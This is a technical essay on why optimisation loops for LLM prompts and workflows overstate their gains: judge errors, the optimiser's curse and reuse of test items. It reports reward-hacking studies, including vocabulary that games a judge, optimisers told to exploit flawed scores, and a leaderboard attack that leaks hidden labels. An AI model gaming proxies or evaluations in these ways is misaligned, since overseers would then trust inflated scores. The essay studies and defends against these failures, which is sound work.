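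Some groups of tasks got worse. On the hardest tasks near a human, with the arm that responds too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The fall persisted in a larger comparison with 18 runs per case. But Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, and some of the many groups will decline by chance. The verifier's predicted score also fell over this range, so this isn't a clear example of performance falling while the proxy rises.

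A count of individual decisions gives better evidence. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from the runs with position errors, discarded every action that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and selected the best remaining action. The number of unsafe selections still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. More candidates meant more chances of selecting an action that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe, and no filter based on the same predictions can catch those actions.

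Here n is 75, far below the 1,400 of the worked example, but the robot chooses repeatedly. Each choice adds a divergence of at most 3.3 nats. An episode can contain 40 such choices, so the total can reach about 130 nats.

### From samples to edits

A workflow loop also selects repeatedly, and each candidate builds on an earlier version. In this respect it is closer to reinforcement learning than to best-of-n. Gao and colleagues saw KL grow roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, while in best-of-n it grows with log n. Picking the best of 20 independently written workflows would involve at most about 2 nats of selection, but that limit does not apply to 20 successive edits.

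Even the 2 nats would be a poor guide to behaviour, because a single edit can change every reply. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that capping prompt length or the number of edits doesn't usefully cap the KL of the outputs. In one production system that Wahi describes, a single prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

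The size of an edit is no substitute for KL. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions that coordinate a team of agents. The correlation between the amount of text changed and the change in the judges' verdicts was at most 0.12 in either direction. Sharp drops sometimes followed strong rounds, so one bad round is weak evidence that a loop has passed its peak.

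True performance can also fall when only the prompt is optimised. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave deliberately flawed scores to GEPA, an optimiser in which a strong model reads a prompt's results and rewrites the prompt. In one task, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint. Optimising the prompt generally lowered true performance on held-out items. In these runs they had told the optimiser to look for loopholes, so the result shows that prompt edits alone can cause a decline, but not how often they do in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA to converge on the same tasks.

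The values of n and KL in these experiments therefore cannot serve as round limits for a workflow. The proxy score is a somewhat better guide to how hard a loop has optimised, and every loop records it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than when gold score was plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score, so a safe proxy score for one method may not be the right limit for another.

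Improving the proxy during the run is more promising. Suppose reinforcement learning covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained proxy for each stage. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes

```
R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)
```

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. The formula is too good to hold for large k, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down once the stages became too short. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank with each new proxy, but the improvement began to level off after three iterations.

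*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a test that looks more like a workflow loop. In each of ten rounds, a learned verifier picked the 32 most promising of 512 programs. When the verifier stayed fixed, the true score of its top choice fell from 0.154 to 0.125. When the researchers ran the 32 programs and retrained the verifier on the results, the true score doubled to 0.306. Every few rounds, the retailer could similarly have staff grade the replies that the judge scores highest, then correct the judge wherever they disagree with it.

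## How much of a reported improvement is luck?

Correcting the judge removes mistakes in grading individual replies, but not luck. Even if the retailer's judge graded every reply correctly, the score would still depend partly on which 50 emails were in the selection set, and the loop would keep versions that happened to score well on those emails.

Decision analysts call the general effect the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer,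 puts the average disappointment at about 2 for 30 such options.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse. The average disappointment falls to 0.54 if the three true values lie 1 apart, and to 0.07 if they lie 3 apart. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

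In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician stresses that the naive estimate of the choice's value is at fault, not the choice itself. Smith and Winkler's remedy is the Bayesian correction that Demski and Garrabrant also point to. It requires a prior expectation of the true values, and readers of the online explainer objected that it is not obvious what this prior should be. A loop has the same difficulty, because it has to use the same few noisy scores to estimate how much its candidates really differ.

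### The size of the curse in one round

Hu and Tang worked out what the curse does to a loop that proposes K candidates per round, scores them all on the same n items and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent. In their model, each candidate's measured gain has three parts:

```
measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate's own error
```

The candidates share an error because the loop compares them all with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, all the candidates look better than they are. This error cannot change which candidate comes first, and it averages zero if the items are new. Each candidate's own error does affect the ranking. Its variance is v/n, where v is the variance per item and n is the number of items. If two equally good candidates get different results on 10% of items, v is 0.05.

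Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains. If true gains and errors follow normal distributions, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain on average by

```
overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

where  σ² = s² + v/n     and     h² = s² / σ²
```

Here σ is the spread of the candidates' scores within a round, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences. The term κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

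Take K = 4, v = 0.05 and s = 2 percentage points. With 16 items, the noise has a standard deviation of √(0.05/16), or 5.6 points, so σ is 5.9 points and h² is only 0.11. The overstatement is then 0.89 × 5.9 × 1.03, or about 5.4 points. Larger selection sets give:

| Items | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
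| 256 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Trying more candidate edits on fewer items can produce an equally good winner, but the logged score will overstate that winner's quality by more. Suppose a team can run 256 scorings per round. Four candidates on 64 items each and sixteen candidates on 16 items each both give the winner a true lead of about 1.2 points. But the winner's logged score is 9.3 points too high with sixteen candidates, compared with 2.3 with four.

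The formula describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. When most proposals are harmful, acceptance adds more bias, because the loop accepts a harmful candidate only when luck makes it score above the incumbent. For example, if a candidate is truly 5.6 points worse than the incumbent and the comparison has 5.6 points of noise, the loop accepts it about one time in six. In those cases, the measured gain averages +2.9 points.

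Hu and Tang compared the model, including this acceptance effect, with edits that real loops accepted in their first round. They took the spread of true gains from a separate pilot. With 16 items, the gains from these edits were overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 items the overstatement was 3.2 points and the prediction 3.8, and with 256 items the overstatement was 0.1 and the prediction 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. In one setting with 16 items the overstatement was 12.9 points when the model predicted 7.0, and in another it was 1.9 when the model predicted 5.9.

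### Twenty rounds on the same items

The formula does not cover a full run, which reuses its selection set for many rounds. Hu and Tang measured the effect of this reuse in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and tests fixed in writing before the first run. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own one-sentence instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request) and GSM8K. The editing model saw examples of failures from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the measurement.

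The table shows averages over eight runs that used the plain rule of keeping whatever scores better. The gain is the change in accuracy on 600 held-out items, and the gap is the final selection score minus the final held-out accuracy. Both are in percentage points.

| Setting | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 256 items | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
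| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256 items. The reduction was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77, where it narrowly missed (p = 0.058).

The larger set also clearly led to better instructions on TREC, because many real improvements were available there. On GSM8K the difference between 16 and 256 items was well within what chance could produce, and none of the rules that Hu and Tang tried gained more than 3.1 points. Even with 256 items, 49 of the 150 edits that loops accepted across the four settings lowered held-out accuracy, 17 of them by at least 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement.

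Hu and Tang expected held-out accuracy on Banking77 to fall, because in three exploratory runs with 16 items it had ended 5.4 points below the starting instruction while the selection score rose, as in over-optimisation. The decline did not replicate. In the eight pre-registered runs, accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, with a standard error of 0.7, and it fell in only four of them. The selection score still rose by 12.5 points over 20 rounds, so a team watching that score would have seen apparent progress even though the final instruction was about as accurate as the first.

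A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, and companies usually start from a better one, so Hu and Tang also ran loops from an instruction that an earlier loop had already improved, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the score rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real. These are averages over eight runs per condition, but Hu and Tang added four of those runs after seeing the results of the first four, so the evidence is weaker than in the pre-registered study. It still suggests that luck makes up a larger share of a loop's reported gain later in the loop's useful life.

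### Would a stricter acceptance rule help?

If noise lets bad edits in, an obvious response is to demand more evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules in the pre-registered study:

- A McNemar test accepts a candidate only if it wins so many more items than it loses that chance would rarely explain the difference.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
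- A "Bayes gate" estimates each candidate's true gain from its score and from the range of true gains in a pilot, and accepts the best candidate if that estimate and the measured gain are both positive.

Stricter rules worked for single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average decision under the plain rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28 points. The gate did better mostly by accepting fewer edits. It accepted an edit in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the plain rule. More than half of the edits the gate accepted were still harmful.

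Over whole runs with 16 items, none of the three beat the plain rule. Runs with the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher), and runs with select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. The McNemar test did much worse on TREC, where its runs ended 7.4 points below the plain rule's with the small model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. With the small model, it accepted two edits in eight runs, while the plain rule accepted 22. In the exploratory runs, an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often one checks the results, accepted no edits with 16 items.

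Refusing edits does little harm on Banking77, where few edits help, but much more on TREC, where the first rewrite is usually a large improvement. A rule that rejects almost every edit has almost the same effect as stopping before the first edit. The results are evidence against treating a significance test on a small reused set as a safe default. They cover only instructions for short tasks with fixed answers, and they do not rule out a small benefit from select-then-confirm.

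### Lock-in

One possible reason the plain rule held up so well is that it becomes stricter by itself. Suppose the retailer's incumbent would pass 36 of 50 emails on average but got lucky and scored 40. A new candidate that would average 38 is better, but it will usually score below 40, and the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. The incumbent's luck acts as a hidden threshold that keeps out modest improvements as well as harmful edits.

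Several measurements fit this account. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in the last ten, relative to the error in the starting instruction's score. When loops accepted an edit over an incumbent already chosen on the same items, they overstated the gain by 5.2 points, although the model for fresh items predicts 9.7. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items. The share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that did beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%.

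That last comparison may overstate how often loops reject good edits late in a run, because most of these edits gained less than 1.8 points and may not be improvements at all. The share of candidates that improved by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as fast as the apparent share. The threshold also weakens if a new candidate shares the incumbent's luck. An edit that changes one sentence of a prompt will probably pass most of the same emails, including those the incumbent passed by luck.

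The most direct test of lock-in is to draw a new selection set every round and score the incumbent again. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items. The loops accepted about twice as many edits as loops that reused one set (33 versus 16 over three runs), but gained less on held-out items (14.4 points versus 21.3). If anything, the hidden threshold was blocking harmful edits. However, this was a single exploratory setting with only three runs, and the fresh-set loops also had fewer valid candidates per round. No experiment has yet varied only the incumbent's luck, so lock-in remains a hypothesis, and its net effect could be good or bad.

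### GEPA and MIPROv2

Widely used prompt optimisers have the same problem. In GEPA, a strong model rewrites prompts. GEPA keeps the promising rewrites in a pool, scores them all on the same validation items and returns the top scorer. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of candidate instructions and uses a statistical model of the scores so far to decide which to try next. It builds on MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024).

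Hu and Tang ran both with 16 or 256 validation items and then scored the returned prompts on 600 held-out items. The table gives the gain over the starting prompt in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The GEPA runs had a budget of 2,250 evaluations, each scoring one prompt on one item.

| Optimiser and task | Validation gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Validation gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
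|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, GEPA's validation score overstated the gain by about 26 points. The overstatement was no smaller in relative terms when GEPA started from a prompt that an earlier run had optimised. In that case, the validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The results in *GEPA* (2025), where the optimiser outperformed MIPROv2 and reinforcement learning, do not have this bias because they come from separate test sets.

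GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set, while MIPROv2's gain on TREC doubled. The difference probably comes from how each optimiser uses its budget. When each prompt takes less scoring to validate, GEPA searches more, and its pool grew to 91 prompts with 16 validation items, compared with 9 prompts with 256 items. MIPROv2 had nearly the same set of instructions to choose from in both cases, so a larger validation set could help only by improving the choice, and it required sixteen times as much scoring. A team that uses GEPA with a small validation set may therefore get a good prompt but a very misleading estimate of how good it is.

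### Scoring the start and the end on untouched items

Accurate reporting and good selection are separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, likewise concludes that the best correction for the winner's curse depends on the decision-maker's goal. For reporting, Hu and Tang tested the simple remedy of scoring only the starting and final instructions on a small held-out set.

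With 64 held-out items, this audit takes 128 scorings, a tenth as many as a 20-round loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loop's own estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit's estimate had no average bias and a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points.

An error of 5.7 points is still large, because the average real gain in those runs was only 6.2 points. The audit can expose a false gain of 25 points, but it cannot show whether a change of 3 points was an improvement. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduced the error only to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that a few hundred items are needed to detect gains of a few points. When the selection set already had 256 items, the loop's own figure was slightly too high on average, but its typical error was 4.7 points,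 compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit.

Hu and Tang also tried shrinking each accepted gain by an estimate of h² from the loop's own scores. This method needs no extra items and removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was 10.7 points. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. Shrinkage cannot correct the error that all candidates share, which builds up as the loop reuses its items.

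A more elaborate method, SIREN, uses each untouched item for both selection and scoring. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then split a separate pool of items many times. They use one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results. The method's confidence intervals account for the selection step, but the guarantee requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and the setting in their main experiments, a candidate that scores 0.80 gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 0.70. The estimate therefore describes something close to an even mixture of the shortlist, while most teams would deploy the single best candidate.

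### How large a gain would luck produce?

A team with no items to spare can at least compare its gain with what luck alone would give. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, did this for GEPA and for SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a text file of advice for a model and accepts an edit only if the selection score rises. They took the item-by-item differences between the chosen version and the starting one and shifted them to average zero. They then resampled these differences with random signs to simulate candidates with no real advantage. They simulated as many candidates as the optimiser had tried, kept the best one, and repeated this 20,000 times.

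The results below are for DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. All gains are in points.

| Run | Candidates | Selection gain | Median gain from luck | 95th percentile of luck | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
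| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

A GEPA run and a SkillOpt run both had a selection gain of 6 points, but only GEPA's gain carried over to held-out items. GEPA had tried three candidates on 100 items, and its gain exceeded the 95th percentile of gains expected from luck alone. SkillOpt had tried twenty candidates on 50 items, where luck typically gives slightly more than 6 points. Any report of a gain should therefore include the number of candidates and the number of items.

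Four runs are too few to validate the check as an acceptance rule, and Giummarra and colleagues offer it only as a diagnostic. The simulated candidates are independent, whereas an optimiser's edits build on each other. In a run with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the selection score on HotpotQA from 62.0 to 77.6, yet held-out performance fell by 3.2 points. They saved no simulation for this run, but if luck was about as large as in the DeepSeek run, the 15.6-point gain would have passed the check easily despite the held-out loss. The plain prompt scored 82.2 on held-out items, well above even the improved selection score, so the two measurements probably differed in more than the choice of items.

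A gain can also be real but not the improvement people wanted. On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt changed the scoring of 18 of DeepSeek's answers from wrong to right. In 12 cases, the model had run out of space before giving a readable answer. In the other six, it had given an answer equivalent to the correct one, but in a format the scorer rejected. Giummarra and colleagues found no case where the new prompt had visibly corrected faulty mathematics.

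### When fresh items do not remove the bias

An audit on untouched items works only if the grades on those items are right. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines what happens when a predictive model supplies the grades in place of real outcomes. Analysts often split their data, choose a policy using a model fitted to one part, and estimate what the policy will achieve using a second model fitted to the other. This removes the selection bias if the models' errors are random noise, but not if both models are wrong in the same way.

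Their construction has a single setting t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum M at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data with all settings equally common, and fits a straight line through the origin. Then

```
fitted line:          prediction = t · M · (1 + t₀) / 2
recommended setting:  t = 1
predicted outcome:    M · (1 + t₀) / 2
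true outcome:         0
```

With M = 100 and t₀ = 0.99, the line explains about 96% of the variation in outcomes, which most analysts would consider excellent. Optimising against the line selects t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 99.5 but the true outcome is 0. Fitting a second line to fresh data gives the same line and the same false prediction. The model is wrong only in a narrow region, but the optimiser selects a point in that region.

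A straight line cannot represent the true curve in this example, but Bastani and colleagues prove that a similar bias can remain after data splitting even when the model has the right form. This can happen if the fitting method pulls uncertain coefficients towards zero to keep them stable, as many methods do. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, and set the employment chances so that no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based evaluation still showed improvements of around 60%.

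TREC and Banking77 have known answers, so fresh items are enough to remove the bias there. But the retailer's judge is a model that predicts whether a reply solves the customer's problem. If the same judge grades the replies to the 200 untouched emails, it will again pass replies that promise unauthorised refunds, so the retailer needs staff to grade them instead.

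## Does reusing the same test items spoil them?

Grading by staff removes the judge's errors, but the retailer's 200 untouched emails are untouched only for the first test. If a disappointing result leads someone to edit the workflow, and staff then grade the new version on the same emails, those emails have already influenced the edit. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and an optimisation loop does it with its selection set in every round, because each score affects what the editing model proposes next.

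Testing many workflows on the same items is fairly harmless if someone fixes all the workflows in advance. To estimate m fixed workflows to within a tolerance τ, with probability 1 − δ that every estimate is that close, it is enough to have

```
n = ln(2m/δ) / (2τ²)
```

independent items. For a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, that is about 1,340 items for 20 workflows and 1,940 for 400. The formula fails if later workflows depend on earlier scores. In that case, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, the number of items needed can grow in proportion to m. Adding random noise to each reported score reduces the growth to roughly √m. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive questions about n items.

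*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses the information scores reveal about hidden labels. A contestant in a machine learning competition submits random guesses at a full list of hidden yes/no labels, keeps the guesses that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. The kept guesses match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 400 guesses, a direct calculation gives a score of about 57% for the vote and about 52% for the best single guess, though both would score 50% on new labels.

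### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the classical remedies limit what the person or program doing the optimising learns from the test items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a method called Thresholdout. The optimiser can study a training set freely, but can query a separate holdout set only through a program that compares the candidate's average score on the two sets:

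```
if the two averages differ by less than a noisy threshold:
    report the training average
otherwise:
    report the holdout average plus noise, and use up one unit of the budget
```

If a candidate scores about the same on the holdout set as on the training set, the program reports to the optimiser only that the two scores agree. It stops answering once it has reported B disagreements.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget B runs out. For m questions, the number of holdout items required grows like B·log(m)/τ², or roughly √B·log(m)/τ² in a second version of the bound. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in the number of items, provided few candidates overfit the training set. The proof assumes that the holdout items are independent draws from the same source as future work, that scores lie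 between 0 and 1, and that no information about the holdout set leaks by another route.

The proof's constants are far too large for a typical workflow loop. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement, its conditions require about 1.1 million items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use, and they chose looser settings for their own experiment. An analyst in that experiment had 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items with random labels, and picked 500 of 10,000 meaningless attributes by checking each one on both sets. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the holdout set gave a valid estimate, and the analyst could still find a good classifier in a second experiment where 20 attributes did carry information.

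The Ladder is simpler and closer to a loop's acceptance rule. It reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a margin η, only if the candidate beats the best reported score by more than η. Otherwise it repeats that best score. Suppose the retailer's incumbent passes 36 of 50 emails and the margin is four emails. The Ladder can report at most three new scores, however many rounds the loop runs.

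Blum and Hardt's proof relies on this limit. Because few improvements are possible, there are few possible sequences of answers, and each sequence can lead a given optimiser to only one next candidate. After k submissions, the error in the reported best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard can have an error on the order of √(k/n), and no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n). The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the reported score. The method doesn't help the optimiser find improvements, and it hides any smaller than the margin.

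Blum and Hardt also describe a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between two candidates. It withstood their attack on 4,000 labels. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had overfitted little anyway. They suggest that reuse often does little harm because people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder.

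### A search that almost eliminated its validation error

An automated search described in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (2026) shows how badly reuse can distort a score. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues wanted to estimate an AI model's score on a 107-task benchmark of computer use without running every task. They asked a coding agent to develop a method that picks 32 of the tasks and predicts a model's full score from them. The agent had the results of six models. To validate a method, they fitted it to five of the models and measured its error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. They kept a seventh model's results hidden throughout.

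Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on the hidden model went from 3.90 to 4.00. A team that saw only the validation error would have concluded that the method was nearly perfect. The search made the validation error useless as an estimate of real performance, but it did not make the method clearly worse, since a change of 0.1 points on a single model means little.

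The benchmark has 107 tasks, but the independent items here are the six models. Each model contributed two errors, one for partial scores and one for complete successes, so the search had to match only twelve numbers. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and the agent could also change the prediction formula.

### Long searches that kept improving

Searches with more test items have often shown little overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents write and improve machine learning programs, and tested it on 30 past Kaggle competitions. Earlier systems of this kind had seemed to overfit, because their test performance peaked and then declined during long runs.

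In AIRA2, the agents train their programs on 80% of the labelled data. A separate process scores every program on a fixed 10%, and the agents see the score but not the labels. The last 10% is used only to pick the final program. Performance on the real test data, measured as a percentile among the competition's human entrants, rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. With a stronger language model, it rose from 81.5 to 83.1.

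When the agents instead split the data and reported scores themselves, the percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier declines to noisy evaluation, in which lucky data splits and faulty scoring code promoted bad programs. Their comparison does not separate these causes, because the new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and moved scoring outside the agents' control at the same time.

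Their evidence against memorisation is more direct. Test performance kept rising even when they picked the final program by its score on the reused 10%. Picking it by its score on the unseen 10% made only a marginal difference. If the search had been memorising the reused items, picking by the reused score should have done increasingly worse. They caution that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

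*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly modest gaps between validation gain and test gain across 18 machine learning research tasks. Six agents each ran three times per task, with 100 steps per run, and saw only validation results. On a scale where 1 is the full range of a task's metric, the gap averaged 0.025 to 0.045 depending on the agent, while test gains averaged 0.13 to 0.19.

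These gaps are absolute differences, so they include cases where the test gain was larger. The average overstatement would therefore be at most the average gap, but the benchmark counts a test result below the starting point as zero gain, which hides some losses, so the true overstatement could be larger. Even so, the gap was 13% to 30% of the average test gain, which is enough to mislead a team choosing between two similar versions.

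### Solutions that fit into a few words

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose an explanation for such results. Successful machine learning strategies tend to be short lists of familiar choices, which leave little room for information about particular test items. Suppose a final version depends on the validation items only through one message from a list of M possible messages, fixed in advance. Then only M versions could ever result, and the formula for fixed workflows applies again. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

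```
√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )
```

This bound is loose for short prompts. For a prompt of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound allows an error of up to about 20 points with 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues point out that it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real strategy prompts come from a much smaller set.

They also tested the idea in an experiment. An exploring agent used validation scores to improve models on eight datasets. Another agent summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 strategies. Without a summary, it only matched the exploring agent's first attempt.

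In a further experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. This one-bit version of the Ladder did at least as well on held-out data as full scores on all eight datasets. It also has a tighter bound, because the whole record consists of the rounds in which an improvement occurred. For at most 50 rounds and seven improvements, with 95% confidence for all of them together, the possible error in percentage points is:

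| Validation items | First version kept | Seventh version kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.7 | 47.0 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Bertran and colleagues give the figures for 5,000 items, and the other figures come from the same formula. On their five classification tasks, with 5,000 to 50,000 validation items each, the observed gap between validation and held-out accuracy was at most 1.9 points. For the retailer's 50 emails, the bound guarantees almost nothing.

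To see whether their explanation could fail, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 saved versions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

This test works well for gains that come from training on the validation data, though an agent without that data could not have reproduced them anyway. It works poorly for luck in prompt optimisation, where the product is itself a short text. Anyone who copies a lucky prompt and scores it on the same items gets the lucky score again. Hu and Tang's one-sentence instructions were short enough to pass the test, even though luck had inflated their scores.

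### Why the results differ

Most of the difference between these cases comes from how many independent items there are, how much information the search gets about them, and how freely a candidate can adapt to individual items.

| Case | Independent items | What the search had | What it could adjust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues, random labels | 10,000 | A check of every attribute on the holdout set | Which of 10,000 attributes to use | 63% reported, 50% true |
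| Aggregated results of six models (Aggarwal and colleagues) | 6 | The models' results and the validation error | Which 32 tasks to use, and the formula | Error of 0.01 on validation, 4.00 on the hidden model |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 10% of each competition's labelled data | One score per program | Programs trained on other data | Test performance kept rising |
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback | 5,000 to 50,000 | One bit per model | Models trained on other data | Gaps of at most 1.9 points |
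| Bertran and colleagues, forced overfitting | Fewer on several tasks | The validation examples | Models trained on those examples | 38 of 102 versions overfitted |

The cases differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show how much each condition matters. The first row does show that 10,000 items are not enough to prevent spoiling through reuse when the search can query thousands of attributes and combine the results.

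A workflow loop often has fewer independent items than test items. Fifty emails from five customers may be closer to five independent items than to fifty. Running the workflow five times on each email, as AFlow would, makes the score less noisy but adds no new emails.

The amount of feedback is easier to control. A pass count out of 50 has 51 possible values, so it carries at most 5.7 bits of information per round, or about 113 bits over 20 rounds. Reporting only whether the candidate won lowers the 20-round maximum to 20 bits, while listing which emails passed raises it to 1,000. AFlow's logs can reveal far more because they show answers beside the expected ones.

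Some newer optimisers withhold these details. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues let an agent study its results on training examples closely, but show it only the overall accuracy on the validation set. They did not test how much this restriction helps. The one-bit experiments suggest that it need not hamper optimisation much when the validation set is large. With a small set, luck still affects which candidate is selected, as it did in Hu and Tang's runs.

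How closely a workflow can fit its test items depends largely on what the editor is allowed to write. A long prompt can contain a special rule for each of the 50 emails, especially if the editor has read them, while a one-line instruction to check the order record has to work for all of them. To limit this, the retailer can show the editor failures from other emails and exclude the selection set's example replies from the prompt.

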